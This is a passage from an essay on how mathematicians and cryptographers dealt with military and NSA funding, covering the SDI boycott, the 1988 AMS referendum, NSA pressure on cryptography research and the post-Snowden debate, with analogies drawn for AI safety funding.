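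Others argued that voters and politicians wanted a stronger military, so scientists ought to go along with them. Thurston pointed out that the mathematical societies were themselves lobbying the Pentagon and Congress for more military research money, so they could not claim merely to be obeying the public's decision. Kenneth Hoffman, who led that lobbying, defended it on practical grounds. He compared mathematicians to the soldiers waiting at Dunkirk in 1940, who would have been left behind if they had turned down leaky boats and waited for a troop carrier. His argument depended on civilian money not coming, but Thurston thought mathematicians could win it by explaining honestly what their subject was for.

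Thurston wanted the AMS to stop promoting military funding and to take no military grants itself, but he left individual grants to each person's conscience. He accepted that people in some fields had little choice but to take military money, and wanted the AMS to find alternatives for those fields if it ever campaigned for less military funding.

Even so, an organised campaign can put pressure on people who disagree with it. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer, raised this objection in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, a 1987 article in The Scientist. He had deep concerns about SDI himself, but he thought the system by which academics judge one another's work would suffer if they also judged which causes were just and pressed colleagues to choose sponsors accordingly. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that research money was already the product of political pressure,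 and that scientists should be free to resist it and to tell others why.

Both had a point. A young researcher in a department where most of the senior staff have signed a petition may reasonably worry about refusing to sign, whatever the organisers intend. A student whose only stipend comes from a military grant is under at least as much pressure. Ruina's objection is therefore a good reason to keep refusals voluntary and out of hiring and promotion decisions, but a weaker reason for opponents of a programme to keep quiet.

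### The pledge to refuse Star Wars money

By the time Thurston wrote, thousands of scientists had promised to refuse money from one military programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). President Reagan had proposed it in 1983 as a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, notes that SDI was in practice a rapidly growing research programme, not a working weapons system. It therefore needed researchers. In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

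Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018) reproduces the full text. The signers said that no defence could reliably protect the American population from a Soviet attack, and that a more limited one would speed up the arms race. They expected SDI money to bring secrecy, since officials conceded that successful unclassified projects might become classified. They also warned that opponents of SDI who accepted its money would help make it politically acceptable. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a teaching guide, notes that scientists could have turned down the money in silence, so a key purpose of signing was to send a message to Congress and the public.

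Other scientists thought the message was wrong. Thomsen also quotes a statement from a 1985 seminar in Washington. Its signers found defence "morally preferable" to threatening an enemy with missiles and supported research into whether it could work. *Against research?*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, asked why scientists devoted to peace would boycott research on a non-nuclear shield.

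The Press reported in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985) that 42 of Princeton's 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed the pledge by October 1985, as had 25 of its 42 mathematics faculty. Elliott Lieb, a professor in both subjects, said that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. By early 1988, the pledge had more than 7,000 American signers, including 57% of the faculty in the country's 20 top-rated physics departments.

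These numbers are better evidence of opinion than of sacrifice. Many signers were probably never likely to receive SDI money, and the pledge left them free to take other military grants. For example, in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) refused support only from the organisation that ran SDI. Most people who worked in government and industrial laboratories did not apply for grants, so for them a promise not to work on SDI could mean giving up their jobs. More than 2,100 people at these laboratories instead signed a letter to Congress expressing concern about SDI and asking for a smaller programme. Safety researchers employed by a frontier lab are in a similar position, since they can object to what the lab does but cannot refuse its money without resigning.

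The boycott did not stop SDI research at universities. In 1982 dollars, SDI funding to academic institutions rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, and was still $101 million in 1987, according to Science for the People. When the boycott began, an official in Ionson's office called academics' response to a recent call for proposals "overwhelming" (*'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1985). In 1988 Charles found an electrical engineer at Cornell, where the pledge had begun, using SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals.

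It is harder to tell whether the boycott made the research worse. General James Abrahamson, the programme's director, conceded in 1986 that the campaign was having a lot of impact and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. A year later, an SDI spokesman said it had had "absolutely no impact". Ionson had set out to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country, but after many refused, he said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. His comment suggests that SDI replaced the people who refused, possibly with weaker scientists, though nobody seems to have compared the quality of the work.

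The pledge's effect on politics is also uncertain. By late 1987 Congress was trying to cut $2 billion from Reagan's SDI budget for the following year. Congressional aides credited the pledge with some influence, but could not separate its effect from that of other criticism, including an American Physical Society study, which concluded that researchers would need at least a decade just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. The programme continued until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed its organisation and turned its attention mainly to shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and that is a much more obvious explanation for the change than a pledge from eight years before.

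The main alternative to refusing defence money was to accept it with a disclaimer. MIT's president insisted that nobody should present his university's SDI contracts as an endorsement of the programme, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told the magazine that "no set of disclaimers" could cancel the endorsement Congress would read into every application for funds. Ionson's remark about selling research to Congress supports Mermin's view, because a famous university's name was useful to Ionson whatever its president said.

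### The referendum of 1988

Thurston and other mathematicians took the campaign to the AMS. In 1986 they drafted motions on SDI and on military funding in general, and more than 400 colleagues co-sponsored them. Some members feared that merely raising the subject would cost the profession money. As the votes were counted at a meeting in January 1987, Davis heard a leading mathematician mutter that his colleagues were shooting themselves in the foot again.

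The society's leaders were divided. Its science policy committee proposed that the AMS not discourage members from joining any federal research programme, but also not encourage or actively help them to join SDI. The Council sent this compromise back for revision by 17 votes to 12, according to the American Mathematical Society's *January 1987 Council Minutes* (1987). At the same meeting, the Council confirmed the NSA, which had its own interest in mathematicians, as a corporate member.

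Members of the American Mathematical Society voted by post in January 1988, returning 7,075 ballots. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reported that this was nearly twice the usual turnout in the society's elections. The society's *April 1988 Council Minutes* (1988) give the official count.

| | What it required of the AMS | Approve | Do not approve | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
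| Motion I | Give SDI no support. Its representatives must not seek SDI research money or act as go-betweens for funders and applicants | 57.25% | 32.54% | 10.2% |
| Motion II | Its representatives should try to increase the non-military share of mathematics funding, as well as the total | 73.67% | 18.68% | 7.65% |

Three further motions, addressed to the federal funding agencies, passed with 88% to 90% of the vote.

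Motions I and II governed only what the society and its representatives did, so members could still accept military grants, including from SDI. Motion II concerned far more money than Motion I but won by a larger margin, probably because it condemned no particular programme and asked for higher funding overall.

In the American Mathematical Society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991), executive director William Jaco and former president William Browder both reported that the AMS had kept to Motion I and that no representative had sought SDI money or helped others to get it. Browder described the result as the inaction that the motion had called for. Both men were describing their own organisation's conduct, but the motion required only that officers refrain from certain acts, so members could fairly easily have pointed out a breach.

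Motion II was much harder to carry out. AMS officers pressed for a larger NSF budget, gave written testimony to Congress and joined a coalition of scientific organisations with the same aim. But neither report contained figures for the civilian share of mathematics funding or a claim that it had risen. Browder noted that more NSF money would raise the civilian share only if defence support did not grow faster.

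He also explained why the society had little control over the outcome. Separate agencies and congressional committees set the civilian and military research budgets. In spring 1990, as the Cold War was ending, the AMS joined other scientific societies in a campaign to move money saved on weapons into research. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that summer stalled the campaign. A budget agreement that autumn then barred Congress from moving defence savings to civilian programmes for the next few years.

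The vote did cause problems for the AMS. Some programme officers at the defence agencies, who had been arguing there for more spending on mathematics, apparently felt that the AMS had rejected their work and made their jobs harder. Browder described "a noticeable coldness" between them and the society. A substantial number of members resigned because Motion II had offended them personally. Most of them also belonged to the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, whose field had closer ties to military work. Senior NSF officials were baffled. A national report had recommended more federal money for mathematics, and they thought the AMS was turning away the military agencies' contribution and expecting the NSF to pay for everything.

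Browder reported no cuts in retaliation, so the mathematician who muttered about shooting themselves in the foot was at most partly right. Hoffman's Dunkirk argument held up better, since three years after the vote there was still no sign that civilian funders had replaced military ones. The two reports don't show whether the vote changed what individual mathematicians did. Some may have turned down grants because of it, or felt freer to criticise SDI, but nobody appears to have counted them.

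Small groups of scientists may have more power when a project cannot go ahead without them. Science for the People credits 18 eminent West German scientists with stopping their government's atomic bomb project in 1957 by publicly refusing to take part. That probably overstates their influence, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. SDI could draw on a much larger pool of engineers and physicists, so it still had plenty of people to hire when half of the best departments refused.

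A professional body for AI safety researchers could adopt something like Motion I by agreeing not to recruit or raise money for a particular lab or agency. It could keep that promise on its own, and its members could check that it had. A promise to raise the independent share of the field's funding would be more like Motion II, and would depend on donors and governments outside the body's control.

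## What did the NSA's involvement do to academic cryptography?

Cryptography is the design of codes that keep messages secret and protect them from tampering. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on it, and the NSA did most of that work in the United States. When university researchers took up the subject, the NSA advised other agencies on the researchers' grant applications, and it could invoke laws on arms exports and secret inventions to discourage them from publishing. Cryptographers therefore had to deal with the NSA even if they never applied for its money.

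### Why open research worried the agency

According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the NSA feared that foreign governments might adopt published codes it could not break, and that papers on the weaknesses of codes might alert those governments to flaws in their own. It also feared that academics might discover something that helped others read American messages, and replacing code equipment took a long time. In 1982 the United States still used some machines from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030.

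Researchers saw a different danger in companies starting to send and store valuable information by computer with little to protect it. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, argued in a 1977 memo that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). A year earlier, he and his student Whitfield Diffie had published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The NSA acknowledged that they had used no classified material, but regarded their technique as classified anyway.

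In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, which became known as RSA. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product along with a second number. Anyone can use the published numbers to encrypt a message. Decrypting it takes another number, which is easy to calculate from the two primes but very hard to find without them. Splitting a random 100-digit number into its prime factors was practically impossible at the time. The mathematician Susan Landau noted in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that factoring is so basic that schoolchildren do it. It now mattered to national security, so nobody could draw a clear line between research on codes and ordinary number theory.

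The NSA had missed a chance to stop RSA. According to an internal history, Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the agency's reviewers had seen Rivest's proposal before he got the grant, but he had described his plans too vaguely for them to recognise the danger. The Office of Naval Research had helped pay for the work, so the NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, visited the office's head to make sure it would consult the NSA on similar grants in future.

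### Grants, threats and secrecy orders

The dispute over funding began in 1975, when a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether only the NSA could legally pay for cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such rule. Two NSA officials visited the foundation in spring 1977, and it agreed to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment but would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave its reasons. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the NSA had "acquired control" of the foundation's funding for cryptography. This overstates the NSA's control, because the NSF kept the right to decide and later used it.

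In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

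Even so, the letter frightened people. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped sending out copies of the RSA paper for a while. Stanford's lawyer thought that Hellman could legally publish, but told him that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Students had less protection, because Stanford did not employ them and might have struggled to justify paying their legal bills. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at first insisted on presenting their own work. After talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman presented it, and the government took no action.

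George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device that his university applied to patent. In April 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. He risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he explained its principles to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After an uproar over both cases, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October.

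Inman also sought a law restricting cryptographic research, but it had no chance in Congress. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, recounts a 1979 speech in which he acknowledged that some people thought the government had too much power over cryptography outside the NSA, but said "my concern is that the government has too little". The Justice Department had already advised in 1978 that using the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional, though its advice was not binding.

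In the summer of 1980, the NSA tried offering money. Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the results of new research proposed by Adleman and Rivest would probably do serious harm to national security, and suggested that both researchers ask the NSA for support instead. In public he said their proposals would be good ones to start the agency's own programme of unclassified grants, which the NSF's director had suggested in 1978 to prevent disputes like this. The NSF then told Adleman that it would pay for his work on number theory and chip design but not for his cryptography.

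Adleman did not want the NSA's money, because he feared that the agency would classify his results. He had good reason to worry, since the NSA had just called the research it was offering to fund dangerous to publish.

The NSF approved Adleman's proposal that December, on the new condition that he report any results that might need classification and wait up to sixty days for the foundation to review them before he published. If the government classified the work, he had to help secure all his notes and papers. MIT objected because the clause conflicted with the university's policy on cryptographic research. MIT also thought the clause was unnecessary, since the university already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSF and MIT agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's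 letters. Both researchers had avoided NSA money, but their civilian grants still came with a security condition.

### The voluntary review

In 1980, at Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, so it could not judge for itself how much secrecy was necessary. Partly for that reason, it rejected a compulsory system and in early 1981 proposed a two-year trial of voluntary review.

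The NSA would say which subjects it wanted to see papers on, and authors could send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each paper promptly, ask for any cuts, changes or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or do what the NSA asked.

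Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed. He wanted the agency to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". In July 1981, a panel advising the NSF called the review unnecessary and likely to damage American research.

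By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and thought that only two affected national security. Everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. Landau instead counts 35 papers, with "minor changes" to two. On either count, the NSA asked for few changes. Pierce considered the scheme a failure because researchers had mostly ignored it. But 46 papers was a lot for a field that published fewer than 100 a year, although some may have come from MIT, which was sending in its work anyway. Inman later recalled that the review lasted about a decade before it "fell apart" as cryptography found more uses.

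These counts cannot show what researchers decided not to study. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant for fear that the NSA would control the research. But Landau reported that the number of cryptography proposals to the NSF had grown by 10%, as fast as in other areas of theoretical computer science. She thought two years was too short to tell whether the restraints were discouraging people.

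The NSA was not satisfied either. It disliked the precedent and thought it risky to review a paper for security while a journal was considering it. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through, which it thought more likely as the field grew. Voluntary review is weakest in this case because a researcher with a breakthrough has the most to gain from publishing quickly.

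Wallerstein warned that the scheme might not suit other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and a single agency understood their work. AI safety has many more researchers, and probably no agency knows the subject as well as the NSA knew cryptography.

Inman and Hellman both had second thoughts. Decades later, Inman said the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared because people outside governments had been slow to use strong codes. If he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could provide codes to protect companies' secrets. Hellman's predictions proved right. He regretted listening to his ego during the dispute, but he would still have done most of what he did.

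According to Stanford Magazine, the NSA learned from these disputes that it would struggle to win public support for suppressing research, and turned to research funding and national standards, over which it had much more control. In the 1970s it had already tried to persuade IBM to shorten the secret key in the Data Encryption Standard, a code widely used by banks, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 would have. The agency later promoted a compromised standard for generating random numbers. Its influence on funding is harder to trace, because agencies often do not have to explain why they reject a proposal.

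### Rogaway's case against defence money

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued that military money had helped steer his field away from protecting people's privacy. He was writing two years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance, and he asked why a field whose most basic aim was secure communication had done so little to stop such surveillance.

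His main example was secure messaging, which for him meant hiding who is talking to whom as well as what they say. The cryptographer David Chaum had proposed a way to do this for email in 1981. The sender wraps a message in layers of encryption, one for each computer it will pass through. Each computer removes a layer, waits until it has several messages and sends them on in a different order. Someone watching the network should then be unable to match senders with recipients.

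Rogaway compared Chaum's paper with another classic from about the same time, by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which gave a precise mathematical definition of secure encryption. Each paper had about 4,000 citations. He listed where the ten most cited papers that built on each had appeared, and the two lists had no conference or journal in common. Goldwasser and Micali's followers published mostly at the main conferences on cryptography and theoretical computer science, while Chaum's published elsewhere. Rogaway did not think Chaum's problem was too vague for mathematicians, since they had readily taken up problems that were harder to define.

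Rogaway thought that the field's leading researchers preferred elegant theory, and that defence agencies were happy to pay for it. One fashionable subject was fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In 2014 a DARPA official suggested that the government could use it to collect everyone's data in encrypted form and decrypt only suspects' records, with a court's permission. Rogaway called this "utter nonsense". He thought that funding such research gave the agencies political cover and kept clever academics away from work that might hinder surveillance.

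Rogaway went through the proceedings of CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, by hand to see how much defence money the field was taking. He counted only papers that acknowledged outside funding from the United States.

| Years | Share of these papers that named defence money |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2010 | under 15% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2012 to 2015 | 65% |

Rogaway also wrote that in 1996 the NSA tried to stop the NSF from giving him a grant. The official in charge, Dana Latch, refused and was annoyed enough to tell him. This is a single account of a failed attempt, but it suggests that such interference is hard to detect, because Rogaway would probably never have known if Latch had agreed or said nothing.

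The NSA also seems to have been pleased with the direction of academic research. An NSA staff member who attended Eurocrypt 1992, a major European conference, reported that nobody had proposed a new code or found a new way to break an old one, and added, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes." The report is good evidence that the staff member found academic cryptography harmless, but not that the NSA had made it harmless.

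### Did the money change the research?

Rogaway's count shows that defence money became much more common, but not how much of it there was. A paper with one small Navy grant and a large NSF grant counted the same as a paper that DARPA funded entirely. Rogaway believed the defence grants were usually the largest, but he could not find statistics on funding for the field. He also counted IARPA's intelligence money as defence money.

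More importantly, he did not compare the subjects of defence-funded papers with those of other papers. If defence-funded authors rarely worked on secure messaging and NSF-funded authors often did, that would support his argument, though defence agencies might have chosen people who were already working on other things. Following the same researchers before and after their first defence grant would be more convincing.

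The timing also fits his theory poorly. He himself reports that two researchers remarked in 1993 on how little attention secure messaging received. Defence funding was still uncommon at CRYPTO from 2000 to 2010 and surged only afterwards, so the surge cannot have caused the neglect. The breakthrough in homomorphic encryption came in 2009, before the surge, so DARPA may have followed researchers' enthusiasm rather than created it. The money could still have kept people working on the subject longer, or drawn in students who would otherwise have chosen another.

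The NSA could also have shaped the field without funding it, through its advice on NSF proposals, which would not appear in any paper's acknowledgements. Rogaway blamed companies too, since most of them did not want progress on privacy either, and he claimed only that funding "may be" a major reason for the neglect. The evidence fits that claim, but it fits equally well with researchers choosing topics that interested them and finding a sponsor who liked those topics.

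The obvious counterexample is Tor, a free network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through several computers, much as Chaum had proposed. It has received money from DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the State Department. Rogaway replied that large bureaucracies contain people with conflicting aims, so some officials can fund Tor while others try to subvert it. This is fair, but it weakens his claim that military funding "invariably" redirects science. He also pointed out that Tor did not come from academic cryptographers. Tor is therefore evidence that defence agencies will sometimes fund privacy tools, but not that their money left academic cryptography unchanged.

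The NSA had conflicting aims. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how its defensive branch quietly worked from the 1990s to make the country's networks more secure and later more private. A cryptographer funded by such a branch might have helped protect ordinary people. But the same agency also ran the surveillance, and the researcher could not control which side used the results.

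Other experts questioned parts of Rogaway's argument. He had criticised differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to statistics to hide individual records, because it seemed to treat the owner of a database as trustworthy and everyone else as the threat. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, told him that this assumption was not built into the mathematics, and that in some versions people keep their data to themselves. Rogaway agreed but expected that in practice companies and governments would nearly always choose to hold the data. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to sort research topics into those that serve the public and those that serve the powerful, as any test of Rogaway's theory would require.

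*On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, urged people to read Rogaway's essay, especially if they disagreed with it. In *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, the researcher alinush remembered finding the essay reassuring as a graduate student struggling to find a direction. Rogaway had advised cryptographers to "think twice, and then again" before taking military money. Henry Baker replied that this was easier for Rogaway, who had tenure, and asked where a young researcher was supposed to find other funding (quoted by Carboni in *Non-DoD crypto funding*, 2015).

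A young researcher with civilian funding might still have to deal with the NSA, as Adleman and Rogaway both did over NSF grants. They could work without the NSA's money partly because officials at the foundation were willing to resist the agency. AI safety researchers who turn down military money should therefore also ask whom their civilian funders consult, and whether those advisers can block a grant without giving a reason.

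## How did mathematicians and cryptographers respond to the Snowden disclosures?

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given to journalists. They showed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of tens of millions of Americans and, through a programme called PRISM, data from Google, Facebook and other internet companies. The agency was also working against encryption. In its 2013 budget request, it sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", as the Edinburgh mathematician Tom Leinster (2015) noted in *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA*. The NSA is reputedly the world's largest employer of mathematicians, and many academics had students or colleagues who worked there.

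### The suspect random number generator

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. Computers usually produce them with a formula that updates a secret number, called the internal state, at every step. Anyone who learns the internal state can predict the numbers that follow and use them to work out encryption keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards the US government and much of industry follow, approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a formula written by the NSA.

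Thomas Hales, in *The NSA Back Door to NIST*, a 2014 article in the AMS's Notices, explained what was wrong with it. The formula uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve with a rule for adding its points together. Adding a point to itself a chosen number of times is easy, but nobody outside the agency was known to have a practical way of recovering that number from the result. At each step the generator computes a secret number r. It takes its output from r × Q and its next internal state from r × P. On these curves P must be some multiple of Q, so P = e × Q for some number e, which NIST did not publish. Someone who knows e can work back from the output to r × Q and then multiply by e:

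e × (r × Q) = r × (e × Q) = r × P

This gives the next internal state, from which a spy could calculate all the generator's later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the spy would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. An outsider could not calculate e from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have picked e first and used it to make P. The same e would work against every user. Hales pointed out that the design copies the method Diffie and Hellman published in 1976 for agreeing on a secret key, except that one of the two parties does not know they are taking part.

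The mathematics proves that a back door was possible, but not that the NSA kept the secret number e needed to use it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a history compiled by researchers, reports that the NSA knew of the possibility by 2005, before NIST approved the standard, and that two Microsoft researchers described it in 2007. According to Snowden's documents, the NSA was the standard's sole author and had worked hard behind the scenes to get NIST to adopt it. Ronald Rivest, whose civilian grant the NSA had opposed in 1980, reviewed the evidence for NIST. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, a post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog, Rivest thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had designed the standard to leak users' keys to itself.

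NIST withdrew its support for the formula in April 2014. In a report that July, NIST acknowledged that it had deferred to the NSA because the NSA knew far more about elliptic curves. Outside reviewers urged NIST to reconsider its legal duty to consult the NSA and to seek changes in the law where that duty interfered with good standards (Lincoln Daily News, 2014). But when NIST revised its draft procedures in early 2015, it left its agreement with the NSA unchanged, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*.

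### The argument in the Notices

Alexander Beilinson, a University of Chicago mathematician who grew up in the Soviet Union, started the debate with a letter in the December 2013 issue of the Notices of the American Mathematical Society. He asked the society to cut all ties with the NSA, and wanted work for the agency to become "socially unacceptable", as work for the KGB had been for many people in his youth. At the time, the society appointed the panel that ranked applications for the NSA's mathematics grants and published the agency's job advertisements.

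Leinster (2013) quoted the letter in *Severing Ties with the NSA*, a post on a mathematics blog. Another mathematician, Mike Shulman, called the letter overwrought in a discussion there. He accepted that the NSA often overstepped its bounds and needed reining in, but he thought that the mathematicians who worked there helped to protect free societies and deserved more respect from their colleagues. Leinster answered that the AMS could not be neutral, since carrying on as before would also be a political statement.

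The editors of the Notices asked other mathematicians to contribute, and *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations* (Harris, 2014) introduced two of the replies. Keith Devlin of Stanford had worked from 2002 to 2006 on an unclassified intelligence project on drawing useful warnings from huge amounts of data. He concluded that mass surveillance was unlikely to stop terrorists because the number of real plotters is small and fairly steady. Collecting more data therefore mainly adds false leads, which makes analysts less likely to persuade their superiors to act on the right one. Devlin felt that the intelligence agencies had betrayed the researchers who helped them after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He said he would not work with them again and urged other mathematicians to refuse too.

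Devlin also said that he could publish his results but that his sponsors had asked him not to make public statements about the project. He was happy to agree at the time, and he never mentioned the project in his regular appearances on National Public Radio. His case shows that a funder can obtain silence by asking politely, and that the silence may end once a researcher feels deceived.

Andrew Odlyzko, a cryptography expert at the University of Minnesota, accepted most of the criticism but opposed cutting ties with the NSA. He considered the surveillance largely unnecessary and harmful, and called the deliberate weakening of security standards inexcusable. But he argued that almost all the responsible officials had supported the NSA's programmes, that private companies were collecting data on a similar scale, and that the country needed an agency to spy on hostile powers and protect its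 own networks. He wanted stricter oversight and did not discourage his students from applying for jobs at the agency.

The editors had trouble finding anyone to defend the NSA outright, and suspected that the law prevented some of the people they asked from speaking freely. They eventually found Richard George, who had worked there as a mathematician for 41 years. George wrote that his colleagues "would not dream of violating U.S. citizens' rights", though any group might include a few wrongdoers. He said he had never heard of a proven weakness in a cryptographic algorithm that was linked to the NSA. He also recalled that critics had once accused the agency of weakening a standard that it was actually strengthening. Woit (2015) considered the article misleading about Dual_EC_DRBG. George's example shows that people can wrongly suspect the NSA, but it is weak evidence about a different standard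 written decades later.

Michael Wertheimer, who had recently retired as the NSA's director of research, followed in February 2015 with three pages mostly about Dual_EC_DRBG. He described the agency's work on secure standards and denied that it had a broader agenda to undermine internet encryption, but he did not deny that it had built a back door. According to Leinster (2015), in *More on the AMS and NSA*, the security experts Matthew Green, Ethan Heilman and Bruce Schneier pointed this out in a reply, "Misleading Mathematicians", which the Notices printed that summer. Rogaway and Hales were among the many others who signed it. Wertheimer may have had no legal right to confirm or deny anything, so his failure to deny the back door is weaker evidence for it than the design of Dual_EC_DRBG and the leaked memos.

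The critics had a much stronger case on the facts about the standard. But Odlyzko's article shows that someone could agree with them on nearly all the facts and still want mathematicians to keep working with the NSA. In a letter to the Notices, Leinster asked people in that position what the agency would have to do before the AMS ended the partnership. An organisation considering money from a lab or an agency could answer the same question before it signs, when it has less to lose by setting a strict limit.

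### Boycotts and refusals

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million in return for making Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, a widely used set of encryption tools. Mikko Hypponen, a researcher at the Finnish company F-Secure, cancelled his talk at RSA's 2014 conference in San Francisco. He did not expect other speakers to cancel, because most were American and the surveillance targeted foreigners.

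More experts joined the boycott of RSA's conference, as eWeek's *RSA Show Boycott Spreads in Wake of NSA Allegations* reported. At least nine withdrew, including Adam Langley of Google and Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). But Softpedia counted 407 other speakers on the programme after the first two had left, so about 98% of the speakers kept their places. The conference normally drew more than 20,000 people. RSA's executive chairman, Arthur Coviello, said in his keynote speech that the press had left out details that cleared the company.

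The speakers who withdrew each gave up one talk, a much smaller loss than a grant or a job. Their protest still made RSA explain itself in front of customers who could buy security software elsewhere. The NSA had no such customers to lose, but it needed recruits.

In April 2014, Leinster suggested in New Scientist that mathematicians could refuse to work for the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, and that heads of department could refuse staff leave to work there. He also suggested that mathematical societies could reject the agencies' job advertisements and even "expel members who work for agencies of mass surveillance", as Boing Boing (2014) reported. Expulsion would have gone far beyond the AMS referendum of 1988, which left members free to take any grant they liked. It would also have punished agency staff who disagreed with mass surveillance, along with those who ran it.

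Stefan Forcey, a mathematician with an NSA grant, made a milder protest. He had criticised the agency in the Notices in January 2014. The NSA expects grant holders to thank it in their papers, and in 2015 Forcey used the acknowledgements of a paper the grant had supported to criticise the agency and cite his article.

### Why the AMS kept its ties

The AMS's president, David Vogan of MIT, sided with the critics. He compared the NSA's apparent sabotage of commercial encryption to falsifying medical research for profit. But when he raised the matter with a governing committee in 2014, he found the meeting "terrible". According to *Breach of Trust*, an article in *Science* (Bohannon, 2015), few of the other leaders wanted even to make a public statement about the NSA's ethics, and the AMS cut no ties. By mid-2015 the leaders had still not explained publicly why they continued to work with the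 agency. Commenters on Leinster's blog suggested that the leaders could not agree on what to say, or hoped the controversy would fade.

Money may be a better explanation than the size of the NSA's grant budget suggests. The agency's Mathematical Sciences Program was to spend $4 million in 2015 on research grants, conferences, student internships and sabbaticals at the agency, while other federal agencies gave mathematicians more than $400 million a year. But Vogan said that the NSA's sum was "not a trivial amount" for the few fields that received it, such as number theory and probability. NSA's *Grants for Research in the Mathematical Sciences* (2014) reports that the programme funded 45 of 304 research proposals that year and would not pay anyone who held another federal grant for the same period. Its money therefore went largely to mathematicians with no other federal research grant, who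 would have found it hardest to refuse.

The programme was only the public part of the NSA's spending on universities, and the agency does not publish the total. It had also given several university research groups on computer security between $2.5 million and $4.5 million each, and it supported summer camps, school mathematics clubs and computer laboratories.

The NSA stopped accepting new research proposals for the 2017 financial year, which provided a better test of whether grants explained the AMS's loyalty. If they had been the main reason, the society should have found it easier to cut ties once the grants were gone. But in 2023 the AMS was still accepting NSA sponsorship and letting the agency recruit at conferences. Habit or the hope of new grants could explain some of this, but there was probably another reason too.

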